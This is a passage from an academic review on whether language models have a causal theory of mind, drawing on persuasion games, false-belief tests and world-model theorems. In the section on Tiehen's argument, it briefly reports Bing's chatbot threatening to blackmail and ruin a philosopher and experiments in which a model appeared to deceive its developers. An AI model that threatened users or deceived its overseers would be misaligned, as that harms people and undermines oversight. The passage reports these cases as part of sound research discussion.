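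Making a question harder is useful if it lowers the success rate of subjects without a causal theory of mind by a much larger proportion than that of subjects with one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that subjects with a causal theory of mind answer correctly 90 per cent of the time and subjects without one 60 per cent. If a more confusing version cuts these rates to 45 and 30 per cent, the likelihood ratio is still 1.5, so a correct answer is no stronger evidence than before. Hu and colleagues warn that difficult versions often also test other things, such as keeping track of more characters or knowing what "transparent" means.

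Whether a model reasons about minds as people do is a separate question from whether its theory of mind is causal. A model might represent beliefs and desires as causes but compute their effects in a way no human brain does. It might also match people exactly in cases where people rely on association. Hu and colleagues concede that people sometimes use look-up tables too. For example, most adults know seven times eight by heart.

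### Behaviour rules and hidden variables

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades about a more general objection. Hare, Call, Agnetta and colleagues (2000), in *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see*, let a low-ranking and a high-ranking chimpanzee compete for two pieces of food, one of them behind a barrier where only the low-ranking animal could see it. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece. It may have understood that its rival couldn't see that piece, or it may have followed a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant animal has had a clear line of sight to".

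Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling a 'theory of mind'*, argued that experiments of this kind cannot show whether an animal reasons about a rival's mind or only responds to observable cues. An animal cannot observe what its rival sees, so it must infer this from a cue such as where the rival's head is pointing. A sceptic can always propose that the animal predicts the rival's behaviour directly from the cue. Lurz (2011), in *Mindreading Animals*, discusses this as the "logical problem". It applies equally to a persuader, which can observe only the listener's words. If the persuader drops an argument about safety after the listener complains about regulation, it may have inferred that she dislikes safety measures, or it may have learned that the argument fails after such complaints.

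Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, replied that a single variable between cues and responses can replace many separate rules. The standard illustration is thirst in rats. Going without water, eating dry food and being injected with salt solution all make a rat drink more, press a lever for water more often and tolerate more bitterness in its water. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes nine rules. If all three causes make the rat thirsty, and thirst produces all three effects, six links are enough. With ten causes and ten effects, twenty links would replace a hundred rules.

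The reduction is larger when two kinds of mental state combine. In the three-proposal example of the previous section, the listener could like, dislike or be indifferent to each of three things, and could know or not know each of four facts, which makes $3^3 \times 2^4 = 432$ possible listeners. A persuader with a separate rule for each listener needs 432 rules. One that represents attitudes and knowledge separately needs only seven variables and a way to combine them.

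Simplicity is a weaker argument for theory of mind in language models than in chimpanzees, because a network with hundreds of billions of parameters has room for far more than 432 rules and was trained on enough text to learn them. The reply is more useful as a source of predictions. *Black Box Inference* (Sober, 1998) proposes a way to test models with an intervening variable against models without one, and applies it to whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. If a persuader relies on a single estimate of what the listener values, new evidence about her values should alter everything that depends on that estimate. After learning that she dislikes safety measures, the persuader should choose different arguments, predict different replies and describe her differently, even if it has never practised doing any of these after such news. If its estimate is wrong, the same mistake should show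 up in all three. There would be no reason to expect separate rules to change or go wrong together.

An intervening variable could stand for a category of behaviour, like the chimpanzee's grouping of threat displays, or a type such as "safety person" with a stock argument attached, rather than a mental state. Finding such a variable would show that a persuader does more than link single cues to single responses. To show that it treats beliefs and desires as causes, researchers would have to find that it represents them separately and can work out what happens when either changes.

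### Dennett's intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett (1987) defended attributing minds to systems on the basis of their behaviour rather than their mechanisms. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from its circuits or program, but would do much better by assuming that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In his view, any system whose behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable in this way really does have beliefs and desires, because having them consists in being predictable in this way. By the same reasoning, a chatbot has beliefs about its listener's beliefs if people can best predict what it will say by assuming that it has them.

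Dennett's stance would make conversational success much better evidence than Block allowed, since no further fact about the mechanism could overturn a perfect record of predictions made from that stance. But the record would have to cover far more than successes, including what the persuader does when it learns that a listener dislikes what it has been praising. In the conversation described earlier, o3 kept praising its proposal's benefits after learning that its listener disliked them. Someone who assumed that o3 was reasoning from the listener's desires would have predicted that it would change its argument.

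The dispute between Block and Dennett matters most for machines whose behaviour would match a thinking person's in every possible conversation. It matters less for real systems, which have limited track records and specific weaknesses. An associative persuader and a causal one also behave differently when a listener has a new combination of beliefs and desires, so someone who accepts Dennett's view has the same reason as Block to test them on such listeners. Dennett was one of the philosophers who suggested testing for an understanding of false beliefs, in his 1978 commentary on Premack and Woodruff's work.

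### An argument that language models cannot have a theory of mind

Some philosophers think testing is unnecessary because the way developers train language models rules out a causal theory of mind. Tiehen gave a careful version of this argument in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026). It starts from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three levels of knowledge. The first covers associations, such as what tends to happen when you hear an alarm clock. The second covers interventions, such as what happens when you set the alarm off yourself. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether the newspaper would have come if the alarm had not rung.

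Tiehen illustrates association with church records from Murcia, Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, rain was 71 per cent more likely on days when the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records attribute this to drought, which leads people to pray and tends to end in rain. The correlation alone is equally consistent with prayer causing the rain. Pearl holds that a learner with only correlations must therefore start with some causal assumptions to reach any causal conclusions. Standard language models start with none, so Tiehen infers that they cannot learn what causes what.

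Tiehen's next premise is that theory of mind is a causal theory, made up of claims such as "belief and desire combine to cause action". He argues that a system that doesn't understand causes can't understand those claims, so it has no concept of belief or desire. He also argues that it can't assert or request anything, because on a common philosophical view a speaker who asserts something intends the listener to form a belief by recognising that intention. A church's chatbot that printed "Please God, make it rain" at all the right moments would be what he calls a "prayer parrot", because it wouldn't be requesting anything.

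Tiehen acknowledges that researchers dispute Pearl's claim about deep learning, and that some psychologists think people understand others by simulating them rather than by using a theory. He presents much of the paper as working out what follows if Pearl is right. The step from Pearl's general point to language models is doubtful, because his point concerns data from observation alone, while the text that language models learn from also records interventions and their results. For example, someone who reads many accounts of people changing their diet, rebooting their router or apologising to their sister learns what happened after they did so.

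In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) tested whether a learner that never acts during training can learn a method for discovering causes. They trained artificial agents to imitate recordings of an expert that first experimented to find out which variables affected which, then used the results to reach a goal. When the agents were later given new systems, they ran their own experiments and found and used causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. Language models trained only to predict text could also apply strategies of this kind to new cases after reading a few worked examples with explanations.

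These results don't contradict Pearl, because the recordings showed an expert intervening. But they show that a system can learn passively and still become able to find out what causes what. The language models, though, had a good deal of help from worked examples and explanations, and the experiments dealt with artificial systems of variables, not people's beliefs and desires. The results remove Tiehen's reason for thinking that a causal theory of mind is out of reach, but they don't show that any language model has one.

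Tiehen's second argument doesn't depend on Pearl. Mental states are hidden, but the words for them appear in text. In "Joanna is crying because she is in pain", the word "pain" is as visible to a model as the word "crying", so the model can learn how the words go together without inferring a hidden cause. He thinks this is how language models pass tests of theory of mind. That explanation is plausible for tests in which the story mentions what everyone saw and thought. It fits conversation less well, because a listener may never say what she believes or wants, and the persuader has to ask her or infer it from what she does say.

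Tiehen also argues that theory of mind is so useful that a system which had it would use it constantly. If a language model understood people, he expects it would threaten them, plead with them, lie to them and ask them unprompted questions in pursuit of its goals. He finds the evidence of such behavior "very underwhelming". In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, but it did nothing to follow up the threat. Tiehen grants that regular deception in pursuit of a goal would be strong evidence against his view, and that experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, in which a model appeared to deceive its developers, may be relevant.

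The absence of threats is weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't understand people. Developers train chatbots to be polite and useful, and a polite chatbot would avoid blackmail either way. A system can also have information about its listener and fail to use it, as the persuaders in Han and colleagues' experiments largely did until training rewarded them for using it. Whether a chatbot asks questions is a better test, because a helpful persuader has a reason to ask whenever the answer would change what it says.

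### Theorems about world models

Other researchers have argued for the opposite conclusion by proving that sufficiently capable systems must have learned a model of their environment. If these proofs applied to persuaders, the right kind of success would prove some of what the likelihood argument can only show to be probable.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment where some variables cause others. Someone then changes the environment by fixing, shifting or flipping one of the variables, or by choosing at random among several such changes, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret is the difference between the average result of the best possible decisions and the average result of its own:

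$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

Here $U$ is the result the agent is trying to maximise, $\pi$ is its way of choosing and $\pi^*$ is the best possible one. Richens and Everitt prove that if the regret is zero under all such changes, in almost every environment one can infer from the agent's choices which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, for everything that affects the result. If the regret is small, one can infer an approximate causal model, which may leave out weak causal links.

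The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose one message persuades 80 per cent of listeners who like safety and nobody else, while another persuades 40 per cent of listeners who dislike it and nobody else. A researcher tells the persuader that a fraction $q$ of its listeners like safety. The first message is better when $0.8q > 0.4(1-q)$, or $q > 1/3$. If the persuader switches messages at exactly that point, the researcher can infer that the first message is twice as effective with listeners who like safety as the second is with those who dislike it. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points determine the whole causal model.

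For a persuader, the variables would include what the listener knows, what she wants and how much she trusts the persuader. A researcher would have to change each of these, alone and in random mixtures, and find that the persuader nearly always did about as well as possible. A persuader that met this standard would have the information in a causal theory of mind. A high success rate with ordinary listeners falls far short of this standard, because in ordinary conversations nobody changes one of the listener's beliefs or desires without changing the rest.

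Persuasion also violates one of the theorem's assumptions. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment that determines the outcome, as when a doctor estimates a patient's risk. A persuader's message, however, works by changing the listener's beliefs. Richens and Everitt expect that the theorem can be extended to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but they do not prove this.

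A later theorem does cover actions that change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, leave the environment as it is and vary the agent's goals. Each goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's chance of achieving it must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices, an algorithm can then estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given situation leads to a given outcome, with an error of at most

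$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The algorithm gives the agent a series of either-or goals. A persuader's goal might be "either at most three of the next ten attempts with this argument succeed, or more than three do", and its first move commits it to one side. The number varies from goal to goal, and the point at which the persuader changes sides shows how often it expects the argument to work. For an argument that works half the time and a persuader with $\delta = 0.1$, this estimate could be off by as much as 24 percentage points when goals have 11 steps, and by about 7 points when they have 101. In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues recovered a good model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

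They also prove that the result does not hold for goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. An agent can be perfect at these goals while its choices give no information about the probabilities. Choosing one message for its immediate effect is a task of this kind. Han and colleagues also trained their persuaders on such a task, rewarding each turn according to the listener's next reply.

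Longer conversations don't fit the theorem well either. It assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, but nobody can see everything a listener thinks. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but a persuader usually can't make a listener forget a fact she has been told. A researcher could get around the second problem by starting again with a new listener who thinks exactly as the first one did, which can be done easily with a computer program but not with people.

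*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything. The goals in its proof still refer to hidden states. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent can observe, it may achieve them as well as possible without knowing the underlying world. In persuasion, "get her to believe that C is unsafe" refers to a hidden state, her belief, while "get her to choose A" refers to something the persuader can observe. Persuasion experiments that record only choices set goals of the second kind, so even a perfect score need not involve any representation of belief.

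Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, weakens the requirement that an agent do well on every goal, requiring only that it do well on average over a specified family of tests. He notes that different hidden processes can produce identical observable behaviour, so an agent can do well without recovering the true one. It must still remember enough of the past to distinguish situations that call for different predictions. A persuader would have to keep track of anything its listener had said that affected how she would respond, which a sufficiently detailed associative memory could do.

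A complete model of what follows each message may still not be a theory of mind. Richens and colleagues note that the probabilities their algorithm recovers don't generally determine which of two simultaneous features of the environment causes the other. By their account, coping with changes to the environment takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. The listener's turn against safety is a change to the environment, so it is a stronger test than a new instruction to promote B.

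The theorems also don't establish whether an agent uses the model that its choices reveal. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that the agent has the information, not that it plans with it. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent makes distinctions it doesn't need for its tests. For example, a persuader tested only on listeners who like safety could score perfectly without representing the possibility that anyone dislikes it.

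## Tests that ask models to predict, explain or act on mental states

A language model can persuade without using a causal model of its listener, so its successes don't show whether it has one. Researchers can test for a causal model without involving persuasion, by asking the language model what a person in a story knows or will do, or by having it bring about a belief in someone by means other than talking. A language model that does badly on these tests probably has no causal model, but one that does well may still not use its causal model when persuading.

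### False beliefs and transparent bags

The first striking results came from false-belief tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kosinski had a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write forty new tasks by hand, so that models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Ullman (2023) showed that such results could be fragile. In one classic task, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the subject has to say what the character thinks is inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn. In many examples like this, GPT-3.5 passed the original task but still predicted that the character would be mistaken in the altered one. It seems to have learned that people in stories about mislabelled bags believe the label. This is evidence against GPT-3.5 having a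 causal model at all, even one it didn't use, unless its only error was about what people can see through a transparent bag.

### Knowing what Mary knows

Later models answer direct questions about beliefs much better, but they often fail to apply the answers. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) has three questions for each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the till. The first question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report them. For the third, the model is told that she paid and has to judge whether that was reasonable. The stories do not use words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that Mary cannot see the mould through the can.

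A later revision of the paper added GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the 21 models; guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
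| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The awareness scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the main character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would get full marks. Llama-3.2-1B, a tiny model, scored 91.8 per cent on awareness, higher than the reasoning model o3-mini, but only 22.1 per cent on behaviour.

Scores far below 50 per cent are more informative, because they show a systematic error. The models answered as if Mary knew what the reader knows. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When prompted to think step by step, it wrote several paragraphs about the danger of snakes and gave the same answer.

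Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer to the awareness question into the prompt for the behaviour and judgement questions. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 on judgement. GPT-4o rose from 49.5 to 82.8 on behaviour, but only from 15.3 to 42.2 on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

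These results are evidence against the models being causal persuaders, which would use what they know about Mary without a reminder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved more like a system that has a causal model but doesn't use it unless reminded. But an associative system would also improve with the reminder, since "Mary is not aware of the mould" is a strong cue for "Mary pays". GPT-4o's judgements are harder to reconcile with an unused causal model, because it still got most of them wrong when given the relevant fact. One could object that buying mouldy crisps is in some sense a bad choice whatever Mary knew, though Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than the models do.

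Performance also varied a good deal with the setting. Several models judged behaviour somewhat better in stories about misleading containers, which resemble the classic psychological tests. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models may have matched these stories to similar ones in their training data, as one would expect if their theory of mind were associative.

### Predicting an opponent and responding to one

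Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found a similar gap when models took part in the interaction. They call predicting others "literal" theory of mind, and adapting one's behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. In their simplest experiment, a model plays a hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which here means the points a model misses by not playing the best response.

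A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, a player who always chooses paper has no regret, while one who chooses at random scores an average of 1 point less per round.

Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8 per cent of its opponent's moves but had a regret of 0.97 per round, which is no better than random play. Mixtral predicted 96.7 per cent and had a regret of 0.54, which would have been 0.05 if it had played the winning response to its own predictions. Telling a model its opponent's next move did not help much either. When Riemer and colleagues did this with Llama 3 70B, it still did worse than a simple program that started with no information and kept a table of which moves had worked.

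Their results are a reason not to treat a model's good predictions as evidence that it will act on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a gap between knowing and doing. But the models failed to use only a simple expectation, that an opponent who has played rock forty times will play it again. An associative system could easily form that expectation without a causal model of a mind.

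A reasoning model, a smaller network trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, showed the opposite pattern. Its regret against the same opponents was only 0.07, slightly better than the table-keeping program's, although it predicted just 64 per cent of their moves when asked. Good play therefore doesn't require good predictions, at least of the kind a model can report. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since they define theory of mind by what a system can do and don't require it to represent anyone's mental states. Even the table-keeping program has a functional theory of mind by their definition. This makes functional theory of mind a weaker notion than planning theory of mind, and an associative persuader could have a lot of it.

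More recent models have closed much of the gap with humans. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both against opponents that adapt. In an inspection game, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and each does best by anticipating the other. Human players earned about 27 points and GPT-5 earned 26.6, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4.1 shirked almost every time and earned 18.5, but it earned 27.8 when the researchers made it predict the employer's choice before each move.

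The prompt that helped GPT-4.1 also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's earnings from 14.2 to 22.4, although Gemini's predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Across the groups, players who changed their choices more often earned more, so the prompt may have helped partly by getting the models to vary their choices. GPT-4.1's results therefore don't clearly show that it already had a model of the employer and only needed prompting to use it.

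Sohail and colleagues also had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at three depths. The simplest formed no expectations about its opponent, and the most sophisticated took account of what its opponent expected of it. GPT-5 beat the human average against all three and did better against the more sophisticated ones, whereas people did slightly worse. From its choices, the researchers estimated that GPT-5 usually reasoned one level deeper than its opponent, which is the correct adaptation. The estimate left out almost half of all rounds because the analysis gave no clear answer for them. Players who adapted correctly more often also did not reliably score higher.

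GPT-5's play is good evidence that it learns about its opponent and uses what it has learned, rather than following a generic strategy. It is weaker evidence for a causal theory of mind. The opponents all wanted to win, so GPT-5 never had to work out what they wanted. Simulations by Akam and colleagues also showed that a learner with a fixed response to each type of situation can make choices that look like planning.

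### The same theory in two worlds and two directions

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) based the tests in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* on the causal account. They argue that if theory of mind is a theory, it should be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent theory combines beliefs and desires systematically to predict actions, an abstract one works the same way in different settings, and a consistent one gives matching results whether one reasons from mental states to actions or from actions to mental states. The theory needn't resemble the human one. A system that treated people as seeking out food they hate could pass the tests of abstractness and consistency if it did so everywhere.

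To test coherence, the researchers described a man called Jason in the corner of a room, with a closed box next to him and a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the fruits. For all 243 combinations of his beliefs, his preferences and the actual contents, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container he would open and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

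They compared GPT-4o's answers with those of several simple programs. One combined Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, while others left out one or more of these. GPT-4o's answers matched those of the complete program best. The test is fairly easy, because Jason has a reason to cross the room in only 4 of the 27 combinations of belief and desire, so a program that always answered "box" would match the complete one 85 per cent of the time. But GPT-4o agreed with the complete program more than with the one that always answered "box", so it must have got some of the harder cases right.

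To test abstractness, they moved the same problem to a foreign film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours. Waiting replaces walking, and action and romance films replace apples and oranges. Every situation in the first setting has an exact counterpart in the second, so a system that applies one theory to both should give matching answers. GPT-4o's answers again matched the complete program best, though less closely than before. The second-best match this time was a program that ignored beliefs.

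The researchers then correlated the model's answers across the two worlds, both for its predictions and for its inferences from what the person did to what he believed or wanted. If the model used a single abstract theory in both worlds, the correlations should be close to 1.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two worlds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| What he will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
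| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he wants | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |
| What he believes and wants, together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |

The low figure for desires would matter most to a persuader whose listener has unusual values.

Even a good causal reasoner could show some of this mismatch. Fifty steps is a short walk for an apple, but an 85-minute wait for a better film might put many people off, so the reasoner could be less sure in the second world that the person would go for the distant option. The programs treat the walk and the wait as equivalent, and the study had no human participants to show how closely people's answers would match. But this difference alone seems unlikely to bring the correlation for desires down to 0.18.

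The consistency test stays within one world. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason will walk to the basket if he thinks it holds apples, thinks the box holds oranges, and likes only apples, but will otherwise open the box. If the researchers tell it that he had these beliefs and walked to the basket, it ought to infer that he likes only apples. In general, with $a$ for the action, $b$ for the beliefs and $d$ for the desires, its inferences should follow from its own predictions by Bayes' rule:

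$$P(d \mid a, b) \propto P(a \mid b, d)\,P(d).$$

Muchovej and colleagues compared the inferences this rule implies with the ones GPT-4o made. In a more lenient test, they checked whether GPT-4o's own predictions, given the beliefs and desires it had inferred, matched the action it had been explaining. A consistent reasoner should pass nearly every time. GPT-4o fell short on both tests in both worlds, and the researchers conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated. That is a strong conclusion to draw from imperfect scores, since people might not score perfectly either.

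The study counts against two of the four persuaders, the one that uses a causal model and the one that has a causal model but doesn't use it. GPT-4o was answering plain questions with nobody to persuade, so a causal model should have been evident in its answers in either case. Its answers fit an associative theory of mind, or several small theories that each work in one kind of setting, which Muchovej and colleagues also consider. The strongest evidence against this reading is the 0.78 figure for beliefs, which suggests that GPT-4o had a fairly general way of answering questions about what people think, if not about what they want.

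Muchovej and colleagues ran the tests in November 2024 on a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and first presented the study at a conference in 2025. They expected other language models to do no better, but allowed that larger ones might develop a theory of mind. GPT-5's results in other tests are a good reason not to assume that it would fail this one. It would be easy to check, since the whole design takes fewer than a thousand questions.

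### Planting a belief without talking

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the false-belief task. Subjects have to arrange events so that a character ends up with a particular belief, rather than say what Sally believes after someone moves her marble. A typical goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception out of her sight. The subject can move people and objects, put things into containers and change their settings, but can't tell anyone anything. The characters go wherever the subject sends them and believe only what they have seen.

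Some goals involve beliefs about beliefs, such as getting Liam to think that Olivia is mistaken about the laptop. The researchers also combined up to three goals into one task, so a move that achieved one goal could spoil another. They set each of 120 tasks in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, for a total of 600. Six models attempted all 600. Forty people recruited online did fifteen tasks each, using a screen on which they could drag the characters around. To take part, they first had to pass two easy practice tasks.

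They also turned each task into a set of ordinary questions about a story in which the goal had been achieved. A model passed a task only if it answered every question correctly. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed, calculated from the published counts and statistics.

| | Bringing about true beliefs | Bringing about false beliefs | Answering questions about the false-belief tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
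| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 76.8 |
| People | 89.4 | 54.8 | (not tested) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 47.5 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76.9 | 36.4 | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 33.6 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.1 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 85.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, did as well as people at bringing about true beliefs but succeeded at one of 440 false-belief tasks. This is probably because keeping everyone where they can see everything is often enough to give them true beliefs, and a generic persuader could do that. To give someone a false belief, the subject has to let that person see one thing but not the next, which requires tracking what that person has seen.

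Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions correctly far more often than they brought about the beliefs. They may have a causal model that they don't use, or they may be poor planners, since a plan has to satisfy every part of the goal at once while the questions come one at a time. Slater and colleagues can't separate these explanations, but either way the results count against calling these three models reliable causal persuaders.

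GPT-5 was about as good at acting as at answering. In 74 tasks it brought about the right beliefs but got at least one of the questions wrong, much like the reasoning model that played rock-paper-scissors better than it could predict. Slater and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that tasks that require action may have become easier for models because developers increasingly train them to act.

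The comparison with people somewhat favours GPT-5. The participants were paid about £9 an hour, had one attempt at each task and were new to the game. In a pilot with text alone, people did so badly that the researchers added the pictures. On the other hand, there is only weak evidence that GPT-5 was more sensitive to the setting than people were, a difference Slater and colleagues stress. The standard deviation of its success rate with false beliefs across the five places was about 4 percentage points, compared with 2 for people, but with 88 tasks in each place, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of 4.

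GPT-5's success rules out a generic strategy for these tasks and shows that the model uses what it knows about each character when it acts. An associative explanation is harder to exclude. A model could learn a recipe such as "wait until she leaves, then move it" from retellings of the Sally-Anne story. Such recipes should fail more often as the number of goals grows and the goals interfere with each other. GPT-5 did get worse, but it still succeeded in 60 to 70 per cent of false-belief tasks that combined three, four or five goals. Slater and colleagues caution that it may have used shortcuts they didn't detect.

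Even without shortcuts, the task tests only half of a causal theory of mind. A subject has to know what causes beliefs but not how beliefs affect actions, because the characters have no desires and never act on what they think. The MindGames experiments by Moore and colleagues require both kinds of knowledge.

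## Persuading a scripted listener

### Children and the right argument

Psychologists used persuasion to study theory of mind in children long before anyone tried it on language models. Barajas, Linero and Alarcón (2022), in *Persuasion ability in children from 6 to 12 years old*, describe an early study by Bartsch and London (2000). Children aged four to twelve had to pick the argument most likely to persuade a mother to buy a pet or a toy. The right choice depended on the mother's concerns. For instance, telling her that the pet is cheap won't help if she is worried about mess. Children who did well on theory of mind tests were also better at picking arguments that suited the listener's opinions.

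Later studies had children make up arguments. *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument* reports two studies in which 253 children aged four to eight created or chose arguments to persuade a parent. Older children more often addressed what the parent believed, and understanding false beliefs predicted whether a child would do so. In *Nimble negotiators*, Peterson, Slaughter and Wellman (2018) had 167 children aged three to twelve, some of them deaf or autistic, hold unscripted persuasive conversations. In every group, older children gave more of the sophisticated, informative arguments.

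However, children who persuade well don't always understand beliefs well. Barajas and colleagues asked 143 children what they would say to a friend's mother to get the last slice of a birthday cake. Children who were better at working out what people feel also argued better, but scores on tasks about what people know and believe did not predict persuasion. The scoring may be part of the reason. Telling the mother that she was an excellent cook would earn full marks for quality, because it concerns the listener and appeals to her feelings. But flattery works on most people, so someone who used the same arguments on everyone could do well on this task.

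Moore and colleagues consider children's persuasion tasks too simple to show differences between adults, because many offer only a few ready-made arguments. Their own game, MindGames, is hard enough that most adults lose.

### The rules of MindGames

A persuader has to get a listener to choose its proposal over two others. Each proposal affects three things, so there are nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the listener knows five. To win, the persuader has to disclose two of the four missing facts and keep quiet about the other two, which would make a rival proposal more attractive. It can't win by talking only about its own proposal. Moore and colleagues had a program generate 10,000 sets of facts and values that met these conditions, and drew 100 at random.

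The experiment uses five cover stories, about AI policy, settlements on the Moon, ocean energy, education, and whether a school should stop serving meat. The persuader sends eight messages of up to 300 characters each. The persuader is told that the other player may have any preferences, may not know all the facts, and may change its mind after learning new ones. Human persuaders earned an extra dollar for each win.

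The listener is a short program that chooses between the proposals by the same rule as the listener in the earlier worked example. GPT-4o reads each message and labels any facts disclosed in it and any questions about what the listener knows or values. The program then repeats the facts and answers the questions truthfully, without offering any other information. If GPT-4o finds neither facts nor questions, the program sends a stock reply saying that it is perfectly rational and will answer questions about what it knows or likes.

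The persuader can influence this listener only by changing what it knows. Flattery, threats and appeals to authority have no effect. The listener accepts every fact it is given, does not consider why the persuader mentioned some facts and left out others, and cannot change its values.

In the REVEALED condition, the persuader sees what the listener knows and values, and can win with a single message. In the HIDDEN condition, the persuader has to ask for this information. Moore and colleagues treat success in HIDDEN games as the sign of a planning theory of mind.

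### What luck would achieve

A persuader that disclosed facts at random would sometimes win. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal, and the other five make no difference because the listener already knows them. Suppose the persuader makes $n$ random draws from the nine facts and may repeat itself. The chance that it avoids both fatal facts is $(7/9)^n$. If it does avoid them, every draw was one of the other seven facts, so the chance that a particular necessary fact never came up is $(6/7)^n$, and the chance that neither did is $(5/7)^n$. To get the chance that both came up, one subtracts the chance of missing each from 1, then adds back the chance of missing both, which has been subtracted twice. Multiplying the result by the chance of avoiding both fatal facts, and simplifying, gives

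$$P_{\text{win}} = \frac{7^n - 2 \cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}.$$

The win rate is 2.5 per cent for two draws, peaks at 7.5 per cent for six, and falls to 0.6 per cent for twenty, because a persuader that draws that many facts will almost certainly reveal one that makes it lose. A persuader that never repeated itself would do slightly better, winning 7.9 per cent of the time with four or five facts. Moore and colleagues set the chance benchmark for the scripted-listener experiments at a generous 10 per cent.

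Even partial information about the listener would raise these odds. A persuader that knew which four facts the listener lacked, but not what the listener valued, could disclose two of them at random and win one game in six.

### How people and reasoning models did

For their first study, published in July 2025, Moore and colleagues recruited 124 people online, who played an average of 3.2 games each. The main model in that study was OpenAI's o1-preview. In February 2026 they published results for its successor, o3, which they compared with the same 124 people. The table shows how often people and o3 won, and how many questions they asked and disclosures they made per game.

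| | Games won | Questions | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, HIDDEN | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3, HIDDEN | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, REVEALED | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3, REVEALED | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Each percentage comes from about 200 games, so chance can't explain the differences between people and o3. When o3 was given the listener's mental state, it won three times as often as people, but when it had to find this out itself, it did no better than disclosing information at random.

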